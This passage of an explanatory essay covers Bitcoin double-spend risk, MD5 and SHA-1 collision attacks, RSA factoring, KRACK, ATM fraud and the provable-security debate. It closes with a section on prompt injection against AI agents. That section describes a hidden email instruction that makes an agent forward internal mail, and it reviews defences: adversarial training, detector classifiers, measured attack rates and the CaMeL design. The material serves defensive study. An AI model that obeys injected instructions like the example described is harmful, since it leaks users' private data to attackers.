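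Waiting for a block does not prevent this, because the customer cancels before the block arrives. Kotliar found small losses on many payments more frightening than a rare total loss on one. The customer also needs no criminal skill, only an ordinary wallet with a cancel button.

### The end of first-seen

Version 24.0 of Bitcoin Core, released in late 2022, added the option that alarmed Muun and Bitrefill. It let nodes accept a replacement for any unconfirmed transaction, whether or not it was marked as replaceable. Developers call this full replace-by-fee. The option was off by default, and other developers told Sneidermanis that modified software had allowed the same thing for years. Bitcoin Core's release notes acknowledged that multiple merchants and services still assumed nodes would keep the first transaction.

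Anthony Towns, another developer, wasn't convinced by the reassurance. He argued that there was no reason to add the option if nobody turned it on, and that if enough people did, businesses would go from almost no risk of losing money to a substantial risk and would have to react immediately. A shop could leave the option off on its own node, but that wouldn't stop other nodes from passing a double spend to a miner.

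Some developers wanted the change because the first-seen custom harmed other users. When several people fund one transaction together, for example to mix their coins for privacy, one of them can hold up the rest by broadcasting a conflicting transaction with a low fee. Nodes then keep the conflicting transaction because they saw it first. With full replacement, the group's transaction can replace it by paying a higher fee.

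In July 2023 Todd, writing as petertodd in *policy* (2023), proposed turning the option on by default. He estimated that miners with about 40% of the computing power already used it. Daniel Lipshitz disagreed. His company, GAP600, assessed the risk of unconfirmed payments and reimbursed clients when it was wrong. He said GAP600 was checking about 350,000 transactions a month and had seen no increase in double spends, whereas he would expect a large increase if miners with that much computing power accepted replacements.

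Sjors Provoost suggested that GAP600's customers might not intend to steal, even though stealing had become easier. Todd thought GAP600 had no clients who relied on unconfirmed payments. He made test payments to Changelly, one of the companies GAP600 had named, and it waited for confirmation. Lipshitz called this research inadequate and offered to put him in touch with another client, CoinsPaid, whose chief executive had said that it accepted unconfirmed payments.

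If Lipshitz was right about the miners, the first-seen custom was still working and was part of the reason for the low fraud rate. If Provoost was right, the custom had already weakened considerably without any change in the fraud rate, so the rate was low mostly because customers were honest. Lipshitz proposed sending 20 transactions between each pair of blocks, trying to replace them after 30 seconds, and counting the successes over a day or more. This test could have helped to settle the question.

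Better evidence about miners came a year later, in the discussion of a second proposal by 1440000bytes (2024), in *policy*. To save time, nodes send each other shortened blocks, and the recipient fills in the transactions it already has. Maxwell reported that over the latest 144 blocks, about a day, a node with the default setting could complete 64.58% of blocks without requesting anything, compared with 94.44% for a node that allowed full replacement. Miners were evidently including many replacements that ordinary nodes had refused. Nodes that kept to the old custom were now slowing down the network by having to request these transactions, which gave large miners an advantage and did not protect shops.

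Bitcoin Core made full replacement the default in version 28.0, released in October 2024. Version 29.0, released on 14 April 2025, removed the option to turn it off (Bitcoin Core, 2025).

### How merchants adapted

Bitrefill had stopped accepting unconfirmed payments by then. Towns (2025), in *[Opt-in full-RBF] Zero-conf apps in immediate danger*, dates the decision to August or September 2023 and could not tell whether attempted fraud had prompted it or it was a precaution. The custom had therefore worked for Bitrefill for almost nine years, with one known fraud up to October 2022. That supports Hearn's view that a merchant could sensibly rely on the custom, and shows that Todd was wrong to treat the defence as hypothetical.

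Hearn had less reason to dismiss the game theory. Mizrahi's hamburger wallet doesn't seem to have appeared, but most miners eventually chose the policy that paid them more. The change was worthwhile even without thieves, because miners could earn extra fees from honest people in a hurry. Merchants could limit the size of a payment or watch the network for longer, but they couldn't make miners keep to the custom. Merchants' good results also gave them little warning, because fraud could stay rare while a growing share of miners was willing to accept a double spend.

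Hearn had also predicted in 2015 that if miners abandoned first-seen, some people would stop selling hamburgers for bitcoins and others would find workarounds. Bitrefill's customers could use Lightning, wait for a block, or pay money into a Bitrefill account in advance. Kotliar had feared that most of the 85% of bitcoin customers who didn't use Lightning would give up on Bitcoin. Towns reports a smaller change, with Bitcoin and Lightning together falling from 30–40% of Bitrefill's sales volume in 2022 to 25–30% in late 2024. The declines in ordinary Bitcoin payments coincided with jumps in fees, and Towns found no obvious link to the end of unconfirmed payments.

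Towns saw no sign of huge problems but was not entirely pleased with the workarounds. More than half of Bitrefill's monthly Lightning users came through a business partner and did not use Lightning directly. Customers who pay into an account in advance also have to trust Bitrefill with their money, and many people use Bitcoin to avoid trusting a company in that way.

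## Cryptography: early warnings from theory, and proofs that missed attacks

Merchants who accepted unconfirmed Bitcoin payments had few losses to warn them that miners were abandoning the old custom. Users of cryptography often get more warning, because researchers attack ciphers and hash functions that still work in practice and publish partial results long before a criminal could use them. Worst-case analysis is standard in this field, and the histories of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 show how much warning it can give.

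### Two files with one fingerprint

A hash table still works when a few inputs collide, but collisions make digital signatures unsafe. Signing a long document directly would be slow, so software first runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, and then signs that string. Anyone who has two files with the same hash (a collision) can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. For example, if leases at £500 and £5,000 a month have the same hash, a tenant's signature on the first is also valid on the second.

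Some pairs of files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes. A function is collision resistant if nobody can find such a pair in practice. The obvious method is to hash files until two match, which takes fewer attempts than you might expect. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although you would have to ask 253 people to have an even chance of finding one who shares yours. For the same reason, finding a collision in a hash of k bits takes only about 2^(k/2) attempts. That is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, for MD5's 128 bits, and 2^80, or 65,536 times as many, for SHA-1's 160 bits.

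Matching the hash of a document someone else wrote is much harder, and nobody has a practical way to do it even for MD5. An attacker who relies on collisions therefore has to prepare both files and persuade the victim to sign one of them.

### MD5: seventeen years from doubt to spyware

Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, published MD5 in 1991. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, date the first criticism of its design to 1993. The attacks then improved in stages:

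| Date | What an attacker could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Nothing practical, but the design had known flaws | About 2^64 attempts |
| 1996 | Find a collision in MD5's core, using starting values that the real function doesn't use | About ten hours on a PC |
| 2004 | Find two files that collide but differ only in meaningless data | About an hour on a large IBM computer |
| 2007 | Choose different beginnings for the two files | About 2^50 steps |
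| 2008 | Forge a certificate authority | A day or two on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, or about $20,000 of rented computing |
| 2010 | Sign spyware in Microsoft's name | Perhaps $200,000 of computing, by Sotirov's estimate |

A certificate authority is a company that signs certificates linking websites' names to their public keys. Browsers accept a site because they trust the authority that signed its certificate. In 2008 Sotirov and colleagues collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 used MD5, and one authority, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those.

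The team prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was for an ordinary website, and the other let its owner sign certificates for any site. They hid the meaningless data that produced the collision in the first certificate's public key, since keys look random. RapidSSL would sign the harmless certificate, and the signature would also be valid for the dangerous one.

The authority sets each certificate's serial number and start time, and the team had to know both about three days ahead. RapidSSL made this easier than people had thought, because it issued every certificate exactly six seconds after the customer's last click and numbered them in sequence. It sold between 800 and 1,000 over a typical long weekend, so the team planned to buy one certificate on a Thursday to learn the current number and aim for a number 1,000 higher. On Sunday night they would buy more certificates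 to push the counter up to it, and then submit the prepared request. The method worked, and the team could then impersonate any secure website. They dated their forgery to August 2004 so that browsers would reject it as expired if somebody stole it.

Random serial numbers would have stopped this attack, much as a random seed protects a hash table. Sotirov and colleagues called such measures "mere band-aids" and wanted authorities to drop MD5. Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, dropped it within hours of their talk. This only required switching to another hash function, but Verisign had not done so in the four years since the first MD5 collisions.

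In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had already infected computers, mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Microsoft update, using a certificate that its makers had forged with an MD5 collision. The forgery was possible because one of Microsoft's licensing services still signed certificates with MD5. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished version of the attack, so they had evidently done their own research.

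The forged certificate was dated February 2010, about 17 years after the first criticism of MD5, five and a half years after the first collisions, and only 14 months after the public demonstration. The number of known malicious forgeries remained zero for more than two years after that date.

### SHA-1: twelve years, almost all of them needed

The US standards agency, NIST, proposed SHA-1 in 1995. Xiaoyun Wang had led the work on MD5 collisions, and in 2005 she and two colleagues described an attack on SHA-1 that still required too much computation to carry out.

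| Date | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | No attack better than trial and error | 2^80 attempts |
| February 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu describe a faster method | 2^69 |
| 2012 | Jesse Walker of Intel estimates the price of a collision | $2.8 million, falling to $173,000 by 2018 |
| 2015 | Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin revise the estimate | $75,000–$120,000 |
| February 2017 | A Dutch research institute and Google produce two PDFs with the same hash | About 2^63; 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of GPU time |
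| January 2020 | Leurent and Peyrin produce a collision with chosen beginnings | About $75,000 |

The first result cut the computation needed to find a collision by a factor of 2,048 compared with trial and error. This warning came 12 years before anyone outside an intelligence agency is known to have found a collision, and 15 years before anyone outside one is known to have found the more flexible kind that had made it possible to forge certificates with MD5.

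Sotirov and colleagues noted in 2008 that NIST wanted SHA-1 replaced by 2010, but that the replacement had "not really taken off yet". Certificate authorities stopped issuing new SHA-1 certificates for public websites only at the start of 2016. Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017, about four weeks before the two PDFs appeared. The best-known early damage happened by accident, when a developer added the PDFs to the code repository of WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, as part of a test. The repository broke because it used SHA-1 itself. NIST has given US government agencies until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 altogether.

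In late 2015 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, estimated that replacing SHA-1 would cut off 37 million people from encrypted sites because their devices were too old to use the replacement. Many of them lived in poorer countries. No forged SHA-1 certificate was known, so someone who judged by observed harm might well have waited, even though waiting had turned out badly with MD5.

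However, some warnings never lead to a practical attack. In 2011 three researchers found a way to break AES, the most widely used cipher, about four times faster than by trying every key. That still takes about 2^126 steps, and 15 years later it is not a practical threat. The size of the improvement and the pace of later ones matter more than the fact that somebody has "broken" a system in a paper.

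### RSA with 1024-bit keys

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In a toy example, the key's owner picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To encrypt the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the owner raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, leaving 4. The secret exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so anyone who can factor 33 can calculate it too. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that factoring would expose the private key even if the software had no mistakes.

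Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. In 2003 Adi Shamir, another of RSA's inventors, and Eran Tromer designed, on paper, a machine that could do the main part of factoring a 1024-bit key within a year for about $10 million. The web moved to 2048-bit keys about ten years later. As of September 2026, McPherrin knew of nobody who had factored a 1024-bit key (*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, 2026). He had used an ordinary desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key from a defunct authority that the Netscape browser began trusting in March 1999. Researchers factored a 512-bit number later that year, but Netscape did not remove the key until 2002.

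The public factoring record then rose twice in September 2026. The previous record dated from February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition, an AI company, factored an 862-bit number using the company's coding agent, Devin. Weis, who used Claude, announced the factorisation of an 896-bit number on 19 September in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

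*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the first factorisation at about 13.5 years of GPU time, or $400,000. The second took about 30 years of GPU time spread over ten days, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). Both used the number field sieve, which was already the best known factoring method. AI sped up the programming and organisation, so a project that would have taken experts months took weeks.

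These two results suggest that the work of breaking a key doubles roughly every 30 bits. At that rate, breaking a 1024-bit key would cost about $18 million, if the GPUs were comparable. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates $30 million, and puts 2048-bit keys about 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

Other attacks forge an RSA signature without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes one from September 2026 that is practical against 1024-bit keys and weakens longer ones in some uses. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computing needed both to forge signatures and to factor keys at 1024 bits. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки.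 ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the reduction at a factor of 3.5 and says that one forgery takes four billion requests. If those requests go to the device that holds the key, and it answers 1,000 a second, they would take about 46 days. An owner who limited or monitored requests could notice the attack long before then.

Some email domains still sign their messages with 1024-bit DKIM keys. Under Florêncio and Herley's profit condition, a small charity using such a key is protected for now, because nobody would spend $30 million to send mail in its name. A key that signs software for millions of computers is a more valuable target and so has much less of this protection, as the Flame malware's attack on Microsoft showed.

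### Warnings with the details left out

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. They had planned to finish in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027.

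The companies are keeping their methods secret. The MD5 team also withheld details at first, but it named the function, so anyone could check whether they depended on it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't say which encryption has the new weaknesses and that the experts who know have had to promise secrecy. The National Security Agency did publish a list of cryptographic methods for government networks to remove, including some that websites commonly use. Outsiders can act on that list without being able to check how urgent the removals are.

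Several of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published an attack on the kind of lattice these standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and would take far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest standard keys. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical.

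This attack does not beat any other at the sizes people use, unlike Wang's 2005 method, which beat every other attack on SHA-1. It matters because the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had expected, and they think somebody will probably improve it soon. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort. It also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing software so that its owners can replace a scheme quickly. The ample warning about MD5 helped only the certificate owners who were able and willing to switch.

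### Wi-Fi: a correct proof and a reused key

These warnings came from people looking for attacks. A security proof instead rules out attacks, but only within a model of the system. WPA2, the standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since 2004, begins each connection with an exchange of four messages called a handshake. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved that the handshake keeps the connection's key secret and prevents an outsider from posing as either side.

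In the first two messages, the laptop and the router exchange random numbers, from which each calculates the same key. In the third, the router tells the laptop to install the key, and the laptop confirms this in the fourth. The laptop then numbers each packet of data and encrypts it with a stream of random-looking bits made from the key and the packet's number. Messages can get lost, so the router resends the third if it doesn't receive the fourth.

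In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that when the laptop received the third message again, it reinstalled the key it was already using and started numbering its packets from the beginning. An attacker within radio range could make this happen by blocking the fourth message. Vanhoef and Piessens called the method a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

Restarting the numbers makes the laptop encrypt two packets with the same bits. Suppose those bits are 0110, so encryption flips the second and third bits of each message. The message 1010 becomes 1100, and 0011 becomes 0101. Both the originals and the encrypted messages differ in only their first and last bits. An attacker who can guess the first original, perhaps because it is a standard request, can work out the second without learning the key. The one-time pad has the same weakness, which is why its proof requires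 that nobody reuse the key.

Everything that He and colleagues had proved was still true. The key stayed secret and nobody forged a handshake message, but their model did not include installing the key, so it could not show that a device might install the same key twice. The problem was worse on some Android and Linux devices, whose software erased the key from memory after installing it. This is normally a sensible precaution, but it meant that the second time they installed a key made entirely of zeros. The fault is very similar to the one in Bellovin's encrypted telnet, and users would have been just as unlikely to notice it.

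Vanhoef could not tell whether anybody had used the attack before he published it. Websites with their own encryption limited what an attacker could read, and manufacturers could fix the fault with a software update that stopped devices from resetting the numbers. The attack showed that a model of the protocol needed to include reinstallation. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a more detailed model that did, and proved that the repaired protocol resists reinstallation.

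### What happened at the cash machines

Mathematical models of ciphers leave out threats such as dishonest bank clerks. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, surveyed how thieves had taken money from cash machines. Banks had concentrated on protecting PINs with encryption, but Anderson found that most frauds exploited mistakes in how the banks had built and managed their systems, and hardly any involved breaking a cipher.

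One clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. Other thieves watched people type their PINs, then copied the full account numbers from their discarded receipts onto blank cards. One bank stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form but did not link it to the account. Without breaking the encryption, a thief could change the account number on their own card to somebody else's and withdraw that person's money with their own PIN.

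Anderson concluded that designers had used the wrong threat model. He thought they kept repeating the mistake because banks hid their failures, whereas investigators publish the causes of air crashes so that other engineers can learn. Confidence in the cryptography also made some victims' losses worse, because British banks told customers who complained that the system could not be at fault, and some banks refused refunds.

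A survey of known frauds can also miss attacks, because a thief who broke the cipher might leave no sign. The banks' cipher, DES, did have too short a key, as Diffie and Hellman had warned in 1977. In 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days. But a thief in 1993 had far cheaper methods than breaking DES, and a longer key would not have stopped the clerk.

### An argument over "provable security"

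The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes questioned the value of such proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which appeared online in January 2006. Most proofs in cryptography are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the system could use the attack to solve a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring. Koblitz and Menezes argued that calling this "provable security" promises too much, because the conclusion depends on the hardness assumption, the definition of a break and the numbers in the reduction.

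A valid proof can guarantee too little security to be useful. Suppose a problem takes 2^80 steps to solve, and the reduction has to run the attacker's method 2^40 times to solve it. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^40 steps, and a modern PC can perform that many in minutes or hours. The system may be much stronger than the proof guarantees.

Proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA, with an argument that people thought covered a very strong kind of attacker. Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument in 2001, after companies had adopted the method. Others soon produced a valid proof for RSA, but its numerical guarantee was weaker. Koblitz and Menezes took this as a sign that few people check such proofs carefully.

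Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their claims were "utterly wrong". He argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than in other fields because an attacker acts after the designer has finished, and will try something the designer didn't expect. A heuristic may be reasonable if its designer knows the conditions it will be used in, but in cryptography the attacker chooses those conditions.

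He also objected to how Koblitz and Menezes treated small changes to a scheme with a security proof. They might accept a version that leaves out a single bit because the change seems harmless. Goldreich asked how anyone could know the change is harmless when the only known proof uses that bit. One may guess that the simpler version is secure, but the proof for the original is not evidence for it.

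Goldreich was closer to Koblitz and Menezes on two points than his tone suggests. He agreed that it matters how many steps a reduction takes, and regretted that theorists often leave this out. He also had less trust than they did in the many proofs that treat the hash function as a "random oracle", an imaginary source of perfectly random answers, although the real system will use something like MD5. Theorists have constructed schemes that are secure with the imaginary function and insecure with every real one. Koblitz and Menezes found these examples so contrived that they were almost reassuring. Goldreich thought that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and wanted to abolish the method, or at least attach a strong warning to it.

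Goldreich's main defence was that failures come from poor definitions of security, which lead people to prove the wrong thing. For example, if a definition requires only that nobody can recover the key, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets it. He also said that schemes designed by intuition had failed "way more often", though he gave no count.

Eleven years later, both sides could cite KRACK as an example. The proof that the key stayed secret was correct, but data encrypted with that key could still leak, which is the kind of mismatch Goldreich had described. However, engineers who heard that WPA2's handshake had been proved secure had little reason to look for a fault in the step after it, and Koblitz and Menezes had warned that the word "proof" could have that effect.

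## Prompt injection: detectors and designs with guarantees

Unlike many cryptographic schemes, most defences for AI agents have no security proof whose value could be debated. An agent is a program that uses a language model to read material and act on it, for example by answering email or buying a train ticket. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read, and the agent may obey them.

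Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, sends the messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. In Herley's terms this is a scalable attack, but it can do the kind of damage that used to require a targeted one.

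### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work here

Web developers have faced a similar problem. Most websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a box, such as a name to search for. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it.

Parameterised queries solve this problem. The site sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and the database interprets the command before it puts the visitor's text in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

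Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers in December 2025 not to expect an equivalent for language models. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), with no separate place for data, and predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden line are both text that affects the prediction.

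David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix a language model. Developers should therefore assume that someone will trick the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

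One simple restriction came from a conversation between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do. This is safe, but a strict version would stop an assistant from checking a private calendar to answer the stranger's question, which is the kind of task people want an assistant to do.

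### Training and detectors

Most developers have tried to make the model harder to trick. One method is adversarial training, in which an automated attacker invents injections and the developer trains the model to ignore them while still finishing the user's task. OpenAI calls its attacker GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injections in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's own tests, about an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. But those tests also use GPT-Red, and a model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against a new kind.

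An outside test gave a worse result. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs competitions in which people attack agents, and it builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a nearly identical set, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The two models' developers tested with different safeguards switched on, so the comparison is rough.

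A second method is a classifier that inspects material before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic calls its classifiers of this kind probes. Its strongest setting, auto mode, adds another classifier that can block a dangerous action on the way out. The results for Fable 5.1 depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded without these safeguards | With them |
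|---|---|---|
| Using a computer's screen and mouse, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |

An adaptive attacker here is a program that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic considers these conditions much more generous than those real attackers face, because real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up and may be noticed if they try repeatedly. That is a reasonable objection to reading 56.87% as a forecast. However, Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve published defences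 they tested.

The highest figure in the table results from Fable 5.1's separate safeguard against people who want help with hacking. When this safeguard is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. That happened to about 64% of requests in the last test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A defence against one kind of abuse had therefore made another easier. However, Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the remaining attacks, because the requests that triggered the safeguard may have contained the more dangerous ones.

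Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Rates like these can become too high or too low within months, because both the models and Gray Swan's attackers are improving.

### A hundred attempts at one per cent

A 1% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of

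1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. If the rate falls tenfold, the attacker needs to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance, which costs very little.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so repeating an attack helps much less than independence would predict. In the easier of the two coding tests, 2.05% of attempts got past Fable 5.1's probes, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about 39 scenarios, but the actual number was 18. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With independent attempts at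 that rate, the chance of at least one success would have reached 95% after 15 attempts, but the actual figure was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The formula exaggerates here because the weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios, so users in those scenarios face more risk than the average suggests and other users face less. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every agent has a 1% chance of failing each time, or that one agent in 100 fails every time. Someone who sends a single email to 1,000 inboxes should expect about ten successes in either case, but in the second case the owners of the vulnerable agents have no protection.

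An attacker can also test attempts privately and send the victim only one that worked in testing. Spammers tested their messages on their own Gmail accounts, and anyone can subscribe to a public AI agent and test injections on it. The victim has no chance to notice the failed attempts. A success rate measured over all of an attacker's attempts is therefore a poor predictor of whether the one they send will succeed.

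Observed results can look much better than this suggests. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules, such as never revealing passwords in response to an email's contents. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that result would put the chance below about one in 2,000.

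Yet the same model failed against the first attack 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer and, according to VentureBeat, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The challenge is good evidence about one assistant with one set of rules, facing people who were mostly playing. Software may also find attacks that people miss. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

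More people are also likely to make serious attempts at prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. David C notes that few websites had dealt with SQL injection before attacks peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to make better designs normal. He fears that the same will happen with AI agents.

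### CaMeL: decide first, read afterwards

Another kind of defence is meant to prevent harm even if the model follows hidden instructions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models and ordinary software that sits between them and the agent's tools.

Suppose Nina asks her assistant to find the address of tomorrow's venue in Priya's last email and send it to Tom.

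1. The first model sees only Nina's request and a list of available tools. It writes a short program that fetches Priya's last email, gets the address from it, looks up Tom in Nina's contacts and sends him the address. It never sees the email.
2. The software runs this program one step at a time. When a step requires someone to understand the email, it gives the text to the second model, which returns an address. The second model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
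3. The software attaches a label to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it. The venue's address has the label "from Priya's email", and Tom's email address has the label "from Nina's contacts". Anything the program calculates from labelled data inherits the labels.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow a message only if the recipient came from Nina or her contacts. If an action breaks the policy, the software blocks it or asks Nina.

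Suppose Priya's email contains a hidden instruction to forward all of Nina's mail to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the only model that reads the email cannot add one. As in a parameterised query, the steps are fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

Fixing the plan is not enough by itself. If Nina had instead asked the assistant to send a contract to the address given in the email, an attacker could have changed the address without changing the plan. Because the labels show that the address came from an email, the policy refuses to send the contract or asks Nina first. *AgentArmor* (2025), which reviews designs of this type, criticises those that only separate planning from execution for lacking control over how data affect later steps.

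### What the guarantee costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that some of them had created to measure prompt injection. The agent works with accounts such as email and banking, and some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. AgentDojo checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's by comparing the final state of the accounts with the expected state.

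CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version of the paper reported 67%. A company would notice the loss, since about one in twelve of the jobs the agent used to finish now fails, but it is smaller than one might expect from a design that never lets the planning model see the data.

A detector can score just as well on the same benchmark with fewer drawbacks. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected instructions and remove them before the agent reads the text. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded with GPT-4.1 as the detector, while 54.53% succeeded against an agent with no defence. Someone judging by these results alone would have little reason to choose CaMeL.

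PromptArmor's zero applies only to the attacks tested, and a differently worded attack might get past the detector. CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so a new or reworded injection is no more dangerous than a known one for the actions its policy covers.

The guarantee leaves out several things:

- **False information.** If a web page misstates a price or a date, CaMeL will put the mistake in Nina's summary, because a summary is what she asked for. An attacker could still mislead her without causing any forbidden action.
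- **Bad requests and bad policies.** CaMeL trusts what the user types, so it can't help someone who pastes an attacker's text into the request. Somebody also has to write the policies. If they are too loose, the software will enforce them perfectly and still let the data out.
- **Tired users.** A strict policy asks for permission often, and people who click "yes" forty times a day may stop reading the question.
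- **Indirect leaks.** Suppose a program fetches a web page once for every unpaid bill. The owner of the page can count the visits and learn how many there are, although the agent never sent the number to anyone.

Some useful tasks also don't fit the design. If Nina tells her assistant to do whatever her manager's email asks, the plan has to depend on the email. *AgentArmor* points out that systems which verify a plan in advance can't handle tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. A developer can have the assistant ask Nina to approve a second plan after the email arrives, but that plan's safety then depends partly on her judgement.

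These gaps resemble the one in the Wi-Fi proof, which was correct about the handshake but did not cover installing the key. They are easier to manage because the designers described most of them in advance. A company using CaMeL knows it has to worry about false summaries, while one relying on a detector has to worry about any attack the detector doesn't recognise.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison thinks detectors are the wrong kind of defence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". He has since said the same of 99%. Nobody would accept a database that ran injected commands from one visitor in a hundred, because parameterised queries stop SQL injection however the attacker words it.

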